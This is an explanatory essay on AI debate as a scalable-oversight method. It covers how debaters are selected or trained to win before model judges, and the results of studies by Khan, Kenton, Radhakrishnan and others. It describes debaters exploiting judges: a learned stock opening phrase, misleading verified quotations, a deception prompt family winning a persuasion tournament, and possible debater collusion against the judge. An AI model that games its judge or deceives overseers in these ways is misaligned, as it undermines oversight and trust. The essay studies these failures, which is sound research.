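# Optimizing AI Debaters Against Model Judges: Better Arguments or Exploited Judges?

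## What does it mean to optimize a debater against a model judge?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue over a question, and a judge with less knowledge or weaker reasoning decides which made the better case. The winner earns a reward, so over many debates the models learn to make whatever kind of argument wins. Researchers hope that true answers are easier to defend than false ones, so that training a model to win also trains it to give true answers. They classify debate as a method of scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when a system is more capable than its supervisor.

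The first proposal for AI debate used a human judge. Most experiments now use a language model instead, because people are slow and expensive. But a debater trained against one fixed model may get better at arguing in general or just at persuading that model.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a simple game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps after being told to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing". One debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters can be copies of one model that trains against itself (self-play), the method used to train the strongest Go programs.

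The running example in "AI Safety via Debate" is choosing a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge couldn't compare every destination in every respect, but can assess a claim about passport processing. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The argument is that if both debaters are strong, each will choose the points most damaging to the other's case, so one short path is evidence about the whole tree.

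Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the judge is an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer questions in the class P. If one model gives it an answer with a proof it can check, it can answer questions in NP. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory limited in the same way as the judge's running time. Theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. The result assumes perfect play and a judge that applies its rule without error, and no experiment with language models meets either condition.

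In practice, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one serious flaw. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They also worried that a judge who already believes a falsehood might not give it up for any argument.

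Debate in this form is a training method. After training, a user can ask the model for its answer without running a debate. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, suspect that many safety researchers have missed this and think of debate as something models do when someone asks a question.

### Why models replaced human judges

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates, since human time would likely run short. People would judge some of the same debates to measure how closely the model's verdicts matched theirs. The model could be less capable than the debaters, on the assumption that judging is easier than debating.

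The one machine-learning experiment by Irving and colleagues involved no humans. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one, and took turns revealing pixels to a small image classifier. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, it sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images. The debaters chose each pixel by simulating thousands of continuations and checking the judge's output on the results, which makes this an early case of optimizing against a model judge. The search also found lies that succeeded, and these clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The researchers suspected that the rules of the game were responsible, because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest debater could not point to the black gap that proves a digit is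 not an 8.

*AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the work, described such judges as models that "metaphorically represent humans" and anticipated replacing them with people, or with models trained on human verdicts. Much of the later research instead prompted a general-purpose language model to judge.

Researchers use model judges mainly because people can't supply enough judgments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gathered 6,476 human judgments over many weeks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analyzed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 from models. Training requires even more judgments, since every practice debate needs a verdict before the model can learn from it. Human labels are also usually collected in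 batches, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the model's behavior has changed by the time a batch is ready. Model judges provide labels immediately, but the labels are uneven in quality and unreliable when a system is being optimized against them.

Some researchers want a model judge for its own sake. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker model as judge because a developer might well use last year's model to grade next year's. A judge's resemblance to a person matters a great deal when it stands in for people, but it matters little in this setting, as long as the judge's verdicts stay sound when debaters are optimized against it.

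### Who argues for what

Experimenters have mostly used two forms of the game. In an assigned-position debate, the experimenter supplies one right answer and one wrong answer and tells each debater which to defend. In the 2018 game, nobody has to lie, but Irving and colleagues themselves recommended assigning positions in experiments because it directly tests the central claim that honesty is the better strategy, by checking whether the honest side beats even a determined liar.

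In debates between a proposer and a critic, the proposer works out its own answer to an open question, the critic attacks or assesses it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. This format is closer to how people use AI systems, since real questions seldom come with two candidate answers. The critic's incentives vary between experiments. Kenton and colleagues reward the critic whenever the judge rules against the proposer, even when the proposer is right. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, which makes it more like a checker than an advocate.

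The usual comparison for both is consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a worst case of the standard training method, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. The consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. Its length limits are twice a debater's, so the judge gets as much text per round as in a debate. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would reject makes the baseline artificially weak. In their "open" consultancy, the model defends its own answer. Debate can therefore outperform the first kind of consultancy more easily than the second, so the two results are not interchangeable as evidence for debate.

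### A story the judge cannot read

Assigned-position experiments need a judge that is at a disadvantage to the debaters, and the easiest way to create one is to withhold information from the judge. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The standard task comes from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters read a whole story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters write.

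Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters because nobody can answer questions about an invented plot from general knowledge. As a result, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of their debates. They chose hard questions that most readers got wrong when given 45 seconds to skim the story, but that every reader with unlimited time got right. For the wrong answer in each debate, they used the one that readers had marked as the best distractor.

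Debaters may quote the text, and software checks the quotations, because otherwise, as Khan and colleagues note, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debater marks each quotation with tags. A program then searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and relabels the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Each debater gets three arguments of at most 150 words.

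A verified quotation can still be unrepresentative. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family is traveling through space. One debater says they are missionaries and quotes a relative's plans for a growing community. The other says they are after money and quotes a grandfather complaining about a hundred million dollars. Both quotations are in the story, but the judge has to decide which one bears on the question without being able to read the surrounding pages.

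Tasks in mathematics, programming and logic have no hidden text. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but is less able than the debater to tell whether the answer is right. Elasky and colleagues stress that a debater can help with a hidden story just by supplying a fact the judge lacks, but with a visible problem it has to help the judge check something.

### How approval becomes pressure

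The cheapest way to optimize a debater leaves the model itself unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the debater writes n different arguments for its assigned answer, a scoring model rates each one, and only the favorite goes into the debate. Khan and colleagues did it like this:

1. The debater writes n candidate arguments, and the software checks their quotations.
2. Each candidate goes into a transcript next to a dummy reply, in which the opponent merely insists on being right.
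3. A scoring model, which like the judge cannot see the story, reads the transcript and gives a probability that the debater's answer is the correct one.
4. The candidate with the highest probability enters the real debate, and the rest go in the bin.

In one example, a debater had two candidate arguments for the answer that a story's narrator felt no admiration for a man he suspected of posing as an alien. The scoring model gave that answer a probability of 99.98% after one argument and 95.4% after the other, so the first was selected. The selection doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a debater defending a false answer gets the same help.

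Selecting the highest-scoring of several candidate arguments makes rare features more common if they raise the score. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a debater's arguments contain a phrase that greatly raises the scoring model's score. With sixteen candidates, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, and that candidate will usually win. The same calculation applies to a rare and excellent piece of evidence.

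Reinforcement learning goes further by adjusting the debater's weights. The training algorithm converts the judge's verdict on each argument into a numerical reward and makes arguments with high rewards more likely. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, has one model write the arguments for both sides. The judge assigns a raw score to each answer, and each argument's reward is its own answer's score minus the other answer's score. If the judge scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5, the argument for A receives +1.5 and the argument for B receives −1.5. Arnesen and colleagues use the judge's confidence in the debater's side as the reward. Kenton and colleagues collect eight separate verdicts from the judge on each solution and reward each side with its share of them, so if six favor the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

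The judge in such training is usually frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the debater's change. A human judge might eventually notice a repeated trick, but a frozen judge doesn't learn from earlier debates, so a trick that works keeps earning reward. Wells and colleagues also observe that best-of-n selection can only pick out behavior that the original model already produces occasionally, whereas the repeated small updates of reinforcement learning can build up behavior that the model would almost never have shown.

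### Measuring skill and measuring truth

The *win rate* is how often the judge sides with a debater. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so experimenters run each question twice, with the sides swapped, and average the results. Calculating the win rate doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can serve as a training target on questions nobody can grade.

An *Elo rating*, a device borrowed from chess, boils down a debater's win rates against many opponents to one number. Ratings E₁ and E₂ predict that the first debater beats the second with probability

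1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

For a debater 200 points ahead, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the leader should win about 76% of its debates. Khan and colleagues choose the ratings that best predict the win rates they observed. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only for debaters in the same pool with the same judge. The researchers also give each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The gap between the two estimates how much of an advantage a debater gets from defending the right answer.

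*Judge accuracy* is how often the verdict is correct, and computing it requires an answer key. In assigned-position work, researchers measure it in self-play, so that neither side is the stronger debater. Win rate reflects a debater's skill only against a different opponent, because in self-play it averages 50% at any skill level. If the judge sides with the right answer 80% of the time, a debater facing its own copy wins 80% of the debates in which it has the right answer and 20% of those in which it has the wrong one. If both copies become far more skilled and those figures change to 95% and 5%, judge accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, but the average win rate is still 50%.

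When a proposer finds its own answers, *answer accuracy* is the share that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse at recognizing correct answers, so answer accuracy and the judge's accuracy can't substitute for each other.

When most proposals are correct, a judge can have high accuracy without being able to tell correct proposals from incorrect ones. If 75% are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for correct proposals and one for incorrect ones. Each score combines the share of proposals of that kind that the judge identified with the share of those identifications that were right. In this example, the judge scores about 0.86 on the correct proposals, zero on the incorrect ones, and 0.43 overall.

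Several papers also report the *performance gap recovered*, which measures how far a result has moved from a floor toward a ceiling. If a judge scores 50% with no help, 90% with the full text and 70% with debate, then debate recovers half the gap. Khan and colleagues use roughly those endpoints, but for Kenton and colleagues the floor is training without a critic and the ceiling is training on the answer key, so percentages from the two papers are hard to compare.

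### What a rising win rate could mean

Suppose a debater, after selection or training, beats its earlier version 70% of the time. It may have learned to find the decisive passage and spot the flaw in a bad argument, or it may have learned that this judge favors long answers, confident answers, or whichever side speaks last. Winning through a judge's systematic errors is judge exploitation. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking, and others call it reward hacking or overfitting to the judge.

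Researchers have found it hard to tell, even in their own results, whether a debater is arguing better or exploiting the judge. Khan and colleagues tried having a second model criticize each argument so that the debater could revise it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and the judge favored longer arguments. For a while the team could not tell whether the arguments had improved, so they set strict word limits.

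The invented numbers below show how little we can conclude from the win rate. The first column shows the old debater playing a copy of itself. The other two columns each show a different new debater playing the old one.

| | Old debater | New debater, better evidence | New debater, exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins when defending the right answer | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Wins when defending the wrong answer | 30% | 50% | 60% |
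| Win rate, both sides averaged | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge accuracy when the debater meets its own copy | 70% | 79% | 53% |

Both newcomers have the same win rate and the same Elo lead, about 147 points. The last row follows from the Elo formula, under which odds multiply along a chain of opponents. For the debater with better evidence, the odds that its right side beats its own wrong side are 27 to 7, or 79%. For the exploiter they are 8 to 7, or 53%, so a judge listening to two copies of it does little better than chance. Good evidence mostly supports the right answer, but tricks tend to work equally well for either answer, so they largely remove the advantage of arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with debater skill on stories the judge could not read, as it does in the middle column.

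A rise in a proposer's acceptance rate is ambiguous in the same way. If a judge used to accept 60 of its 100 solutions and now accepts 80, the proposer may be producing 20 more correct solutions, or it may be producing fewer and writing them up more convincingly. Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy fell as reward rose when they trained a model with no critic to oppose it.

Real debaters don't fit neatly into the table's columns. One that gets better at finding genuine but misleading quotations will lower judge accuracy without exploiting a quirk of any particular judge, since a careful person without the story might be misled too. High accuracy can also be misleading. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters, which came from models trained to be honest, sometimes conceded when told to defend the wrong answer. A debater that always does this gives its judge a perfect score, but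 it has learned nothing about arguing and doesn't help on questions where the model itself doesn't know which answer is wrong. They therefore advise improving debaters by Elo rating and checking judge accuracy afterwards.

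## Do debaters selected for winning make model judges more accurate?

In the winter of 2023–24, Khan and colleagues rated twenty debaters by how often they won and found that, on one reading task, a model judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Other researchers found this link weaker or missing on other tasks. The models in these experiments, GPT-4-Turbo and its contemporaries, are now several generations old, and nobody had trained them to debate. Later studies of debate still start from these results.

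### Twenty debaters and one judge

Khan and colleagues started with four language models: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic. They made stronger and weaker versions of these with two methods, and some debaters used both. One method was best-of-n selection, with n as high as 32. The other was critique-and-refinement, in which the debater revises its argument in response to the most helpful of several criticisms. The final set had seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3.

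The team ran a Swiss-style tournament with 40 matches over four rounds, because matching every debater with every other would have taken 190. In each round, each debater faced the closest-ranked opponent it hadn't yet met, and the organizers then updated the ranking. Each match covered 291 questions about stories that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, could not read, and each debater argued both sides of every question.

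Debaters with more arguments to choose from usually beat less selective versions of themselves. These are some of the win rates before the GPT-4-Turbo judge:

| Match between versions of the same model | Win rate of the more selective version |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 against a single argument | 77% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 against a single argument | 60% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 against best of 4 | 56% |
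| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 against best of 4 | 53% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 against best of 16 | 49.5% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, the benefit had run out by sixteen arguments. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of selection. GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best of sixteen arguments still lost to Claude 1.3 writing one. Much of the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking therefore comes from differences between models, and a better model may simply understand the story better, so the ranking as a whole doesn't isolate the effect of selection. But the link between winning and judge accuracy also appeared when the team looked only at best-of-n versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

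To measure judge accuracy, the team had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge picked the right answer more often when the debater had a higher tournament rating.

The best-known figures in the paper come from a separate comparison of formats, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and the best of sixteen arguments used in each turn. The judge was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help, about the same as guessing. When it could read the story, it was right 92.5% of the time. The comparison used only 47 questions, so the debate figure has a standard error of around six percentage points, but debate also beat consultancy on the larger set of 400 questions.

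In a small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the team's code with GPT-4-Turbo on 40 questions. The judge got 33 right after a debate and 16 with no help. This supports the claim that debate helps on this task, but it doesn't test whether selecting for wins helps further, because Fleming's debaters wrote one argument per turn with no selection.

### The gap between right and wrong

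Selecting for wins could in principle leave judge accuracy unchanged, because the debater with the wrong answer gets the same selection as the debater with the right one. To see which side gained more, Khan and colleagues looked at the gap, g, between each debater's ratings for right and wrong answers. When a debater meets its own copy, the Elo formula predicts that the side with the right answer wins with probability

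1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

This is also the predicted judge accuracy, which is 50% for a gap of zero, 64% for a gap of 100 points, and 76% for a gap of 200 points. The debater's overall rating does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a debater is rated 100 when it argues for the right answer and 0 when it argues for the wrong one. If selection adds 100 points to both ratings, the debater beats its older version about 63% of the time, but judge accuracy stays at 64%. If selection instead adds 150 points to the first rating and 50 to the second, the debater wins about 62% of the time, but judge accuracy rises to 76%.

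Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, and that this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On the stories they tested, then, skill in winning debates helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had supposed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Khan and colleagues called their result weak evidence for this idea because none of their debaters came close to perfect play.

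One likely reason is the supply of quotations. Higher-rated debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and each model used more of them under best-of-n selection. When the team also tried debates with only quotations or only argument, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with argument alone, because a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily in its own words than in verified quotations. If the scoring model gives higher scores to arguments with good quotations, selection will tend to help the side with more good quotations available.

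Part of the gap may have a less flattering explanation. All four models had gone through training that rewards honest answers, and they were poor liars to begin with. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) finds that models are rated more persuasive when they argue for the position they would have chosen anyway than when they argue against it. A model that has read the story will usually have chosen the right answer, so some of the apparent advantage of truth could come from arguing for one's own view. On a question where the model is confidently wrong, that advantage would help the wrong side.

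Honesty training can explain why there is a gap, but it explains less well why the gap widened under best-of-n selection. An argument that half-concedes the point gets a low score, so selection should discard the weakest arguments for the wrong answer and make that side look better.

### Why better consultants make the judge worse

With consultants, Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend. As they selected consultants more heavily for persuasiveness, judge accuracy fell.

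The arithmetic of consultancy makes this hard to avoid, because half of all consultants defend the wrong answer. If the judge agrees with right consultants at rate R and with wrong ones at rate W, its accuracy is

½R + ½(1 − W).

In Fleming's replication, which used consultants without any selection, the judge agreed with the right consultant on 39 of 40 questions and with the wrong one on 27, so R was 97.5% and W was 67.5%. That gives an accuracy of 65% (Fleming reports 57.5%, which doesn't follow from the counts). Right consultants could improve by at most 2.5 percentage points, while wrong consultants could improve by 32.5, and each point the wrong consultants gained would lower the judge's accuracy by half a point. If consultants persuaded the judge every time, whichever side they argued, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

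Khan and colleagues add that honesty training leaves models good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve arguments for wrong answers. They suspect selection gives the consultant a chance to "explore deceptive approaches". A consultant can quote a misleading passage and omit the one that contradicts it, and a judge without access to the story may never see the omitted passage.

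In a debate, an opponent can quote that second passage. Together, the two results show that selecting for a judge's approval doesn't filter out false arguments, since it made false answers more convincing when the judge heard only one side. Debate did better because the opponent's replies to those arguments had been selected in the same way.

### The scoring model was also the judge

GPT-4-Turbo both scored the candidate arguments in the best-of-n procedure and judged the debates. The team chose this setup to simulate optimizing a debater against its judge, and found that using the same model for both roles gave the largest gains in rating and accuracy. It also means that GPT-4-Turbo had already scored each argument in the debate above the other candidates before judging it. Measuring accuracy on new questions protects against debaters that happened to suit the old questions, but not against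 debaters that suit GPT-4-Turbo.

Khan and colleagues also tried scoring the arguments with GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, while keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Judge accuracy fell, and the link between a debater's rating and judge accuracy weakened. The comparison is rough because the team reused the ratings from the original tournament, although changing the scorer may have changed how strong each debater was.

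The drop has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4-Base was strongly biased toward answers in a particular position, so it may have scored arguments badly and picked worse ones. Or some of the original gain may have come from choosing arguments that appealed to GPT-4-Turbo in particular. Even then, this would not be judge exploitation in the usual sense, because the judge got more questions right. An argument can suit one judge because it contains a trick, or because it presents sound evidence in a way that judge can follow. The upward trend persisted when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the tournament debates, so a quirk of GPT-4-Turbo is unlikely to explain all of it.

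### Selecting instructions instead of arguments

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar link on the same kind of stories by selecting the debater's prompts while keeping its model fixed. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality ("You use logical deduction to win debates"), authority, flattery and deception ("You invent data"). In each generation, the prompts competed in a Swiss-style tournament. The researchers then discarded the lower-rated half of each family and had a language model write variations on the rest. After twenty generations with a small Qwen 2.5 model, a prompt's rating correlated with the judge's accuracy on new questions at 0.892.

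The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a run with ten questions. The pool also included a control family of deliberately inept prompts, for which the researchers kept the losers and discarded the winners. Prompts selected to lose may well give the judge little useful information, and a cluster of them at the bottom of both scales could produce a high correlation even without a trend among the competent prompts.

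Reedi and colleagues also ran a version of the tournament that rewarded pairs of prompts for helping the judge reach the right answer. Compared with those prompts, the ones selected for persuasion usually lost less accuracy between the training questions and new ones, and often did as well or better on the new ones. With so few training questions, prompts selected using the correct answers can easily overfit to them, and the persuasion tournament didn't use those answers.

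The winning prompts are more worrying. In one run, the rationality family led for most of the tournament, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. The researchers advise against selecting for persuasion alone because it can reward deceptive strategies. Twenty generations may have been too few to show how judge accuracy changes once deceptive prompts take over.

### A broad claim from one task

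In the first version of their abstract, Khan and colleagues wrote that "debate consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". A reader soon objected that the experiments showed this only for QuALITY, and only when the debaters knew something that an otherwise similar judge did not. The reader argued that debates about stories hidden from the judge might differ greatly from those in which people would eventually need help. The reader also believed that debate had failed on other tasks and wanted the paper to mention those failures.

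The team accepted most of this. They replied that they had been trying to keep the abstract short and would add caveats, and in the final version the sentence begins "On the QuALITY comprehension task". They also pointed to the failures reported in their appendix. Another reader suggested changing "leads" to "led" in the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, because people who read only the title might take it as a general finding about persuasion. Others answered that a title has no room for every condition, and the title stayed the same.

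The team turned to hidden stories after earlier experiments, described in the appendix, mostly failed. They first tried to improve GPT-4's answers to ordinary test questions through debate, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. Across ten benchmarks, debate beat the simpler methods only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also failed to help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on general-knowledge questions. On very hard science questions, the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case.

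Khan and colleagues offered two explanations. A judge that can see the whole question can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. False answers to mathematics problems are also hard to defend, so debaters assigned to them often gave up. In a long story, a debater can almost always find a quote to support either side. These are reasonable grounds for choosing QuALITY, but the positive result therefore comes from a task the team chose partly because debate worked on it.

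### When the judge can see the problem

A few months later, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested the link on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In three, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Five were closed tasks, with no hidden text, on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth combined questions with images.

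The five rated debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four arguments. Each debate had a single round, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the main judge. Only one debater was produced by selection, so most of the differences in strength came from using different models.

All five debaters did better when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues found that this gap widened with debater skill, but here it did not clearly do so. It seemed to grow slightly on the hidden-text tasks and showed no clear trend on the closed tasks.

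Kenton and colleagues write in their abstract, without distinguishing between types of task, that stronger debaters increase judge accuracy, "though more modestly than in previous studies". Their plots support this for the hidden-text tasks, where judge accuracy rises with the debaters' ratings. On the closed tasks, the debaters are close together in both rating and judge accuracy. These results better fit the description in a small follow-up on mathematics problems, where the paper is reported as finding no link between debater strength and judge accuracy on tasks where the judge can see the problem.

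The flat result on closed tasks isn't strong evidence that skill is useless there, though, because results from five debaters with nearly the same rating can't show much about the effect of a large difference in rating. The ratings may be close partly because a judge that can work out the answer alone is less likely to be swayed by either debater, which limits how much more often good debaters can win than bad ones.

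The debater that chose the best of four arguments comes closest to testing selection in this study. It got a higher rating than plain Gemini Pro 1.5, but judge accuracy did not rise significantly. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign for training with debate, because best-of-n selection approximates training with less compute. They had the model compare its four arguments directly and name the most persuasive, while the earlier study by Khan and colleagues scored up to 32 arguments separately by the judge's own probabilities. Four arguments may also be too few to show an effect, given the small differences between versions of GPT-4-Turbo.

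Kenton and colleagues also read transcripts of debates that their strongest judge got wrong. The judge's own faulty reasoning caused eleven of the twelve errors they examined in a set of logic puzzles. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument and the judge failed to use that point, so better debaters can't do much about such errors.

The follow-up used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions and had debaters argue in single-turn debates over which of two answers was correct. They used seven debaters and four judges, ranging from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and rated the debaters in a full round robin. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge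 answer alone. This small experiment adds to the doubts about a general link between persuasiveness and accuracy, but it did not test selection for winning, because its debaters differed only in which model they used.

Researchers have since run debates with far stronger models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes debates with many pairings of debaters and judges, using a setup modeled on that of Kenton and colleagues. Its results are consistent with judge accuracy rising as the models improve. The paper assumes that the two debaters will oppose each other, but cautions that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

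Even with no hidden text, the effect of debate depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. The debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both judges started with high accuracy, which left more room for debate to lower it than to raise it.

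Elasky and colleagues give the most specific account of when debate helps on visible problems. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic tasks, with the stronger model as both proposer and critic. Compared with open consultancy, debate improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at spotting errors, and the judge did much less checking once it could read a critic's opinion. It tended to summarize the objection as one more opinion, much as the judge in the logic puzzles had passed over a correct rebuttal.

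Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and they did not select their critics for winning. If the pattern holds, though, selecting a critic for persuasiveness would help on visible problems only if it also made the critic better at finding real errors and the judge checked those errors.

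## Does training debaters to win make model judges more accurate?

Two studies went beyond selection and trained debaters to win assigned-position debates about stories the judge could not read. Radhakrishnan ran the first at Anthropic in 2023 with versions of Claude 2, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran the second at New York University in 2024 with a much smaller open model. In both, the debaters learned to win more often. Judge accuracy also rose by four to five percentage points in both, but Radhakrishnan got the rise by training the judge, while Arnesen and colleagues got it by training the debaters.

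### One model, both sides

In the debates in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, each side made one argument without seeing the other's, because debaters in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost track of the argument over several rounds. One model wrote both arguments, and the reward for each was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers.

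This difference translates directly into the judge's confidence. If the judge gives the debater's answer a probability of p, the reward is

log(p / (1 − p)).

The reward is 0 when the judge is undecided, about 1.5 when the judge is 82% confident, and about 2.9 at 95%. The opposing argument receives the negative of that number, so the two rewards sum to zero and the model gains nothing from a habit that makes both of its arguments equally appealing. Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a model trained to predict which texts people prefer, then found that the debaters were much the same without it.

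Training and best-of-n selection each raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and the gains added up. The strongest debater had 50 steps of training and used the best of 16 arguments, so its arguments still varied enough after training for selection to help. The same judge picked the arguments and decided the debates, so Radhakrishnan treated the gain from selection mainly as a sanity check. He also read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the trained debater was better at finding evidence for its side.

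A debater's skill rating had no strong effect on how often the judge was right when the debater faced a copy of itself. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough for an effect to appear. When debaters differed in skill, a stronger one with the wrong answer could often beat a weaker one with the right answer.

One of the published debates, in which the strongest debater argued both sides, suggests how skill can help both sides. The question is which building a man named Dan directs a character named Blote to in a story. For the wrong answer, a time machine factory, the debater quoted Dan finding a listing for "Time, Incorporated" and Blote admiring the "assembly area" when they arrived. Both quotations are genuine, but Dan is tricking Blote, and the building is a prison, where people "do time". For the right answer, the debater quoted the passage that reveals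 the trick. The quotation checker required a close match and labeled that passage unverified, so a judge following its instructions would have discounted the best evidence in the debate.

### Training the judge on right answers

Radhakrishnan then trained the judge alongside the debater. On 1,586 questions, the judge learned to predict the right answer from the two arguments. A "blind" judge had the same training but saw only the question and the two answers. Their accuracy on 500 new questions was:

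| Training steps | Judge that read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure for the first judge is an average over all the debaters, weak and strong, so the 4.6-point gain came from the judge improving. Reading the arguments raised accuracy over the blind judge's by about 6 points at the start and about 11 at the end. The blind judge scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the wording of some questions hinted at the answer or because some of the stories were in the model's training data.

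Training the judge along with the debater also eliminated a trick, Radhakrishnan reported in a comment on the update. In the first runs, which had a fixed judge, the debater learned to begin its arguments for wrong answers with a stock concession that the other choice might look correct at first glance, but a closer look supported this one. The judge favored arguments with this opening. A judge that learns which answers were right probably also learns to associate the opening with wrong answers.

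The same reasoning casts some doubt on the 77.7%. A judge trained on one family of debaters could learn to recognize how they write when they defend an answer they would not otherwise give. That would raise its accuracy on new questions without making it better at weighing evidence, and the gain would disappear with debaters that write differently. Radhakrishnan reported no test with debaters from another model.

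### A judge that learned from people

Arnesen and colleagues kept their judge fixed while the debaters trained, but they fine-tuned it first because GPT-4-Turbo had two weaknesses as a judge. Its probabilities were overconfident, which made them a crude source of rewards. It also agreed with a lone, untrained consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants had the right answer. If debate had outperformed consultancy with that judge, it might have been only because the judge tended to agree with whoever was speaking. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Michael made the same criticism of Khan and colleagues' earlier consultancy results, in which the judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

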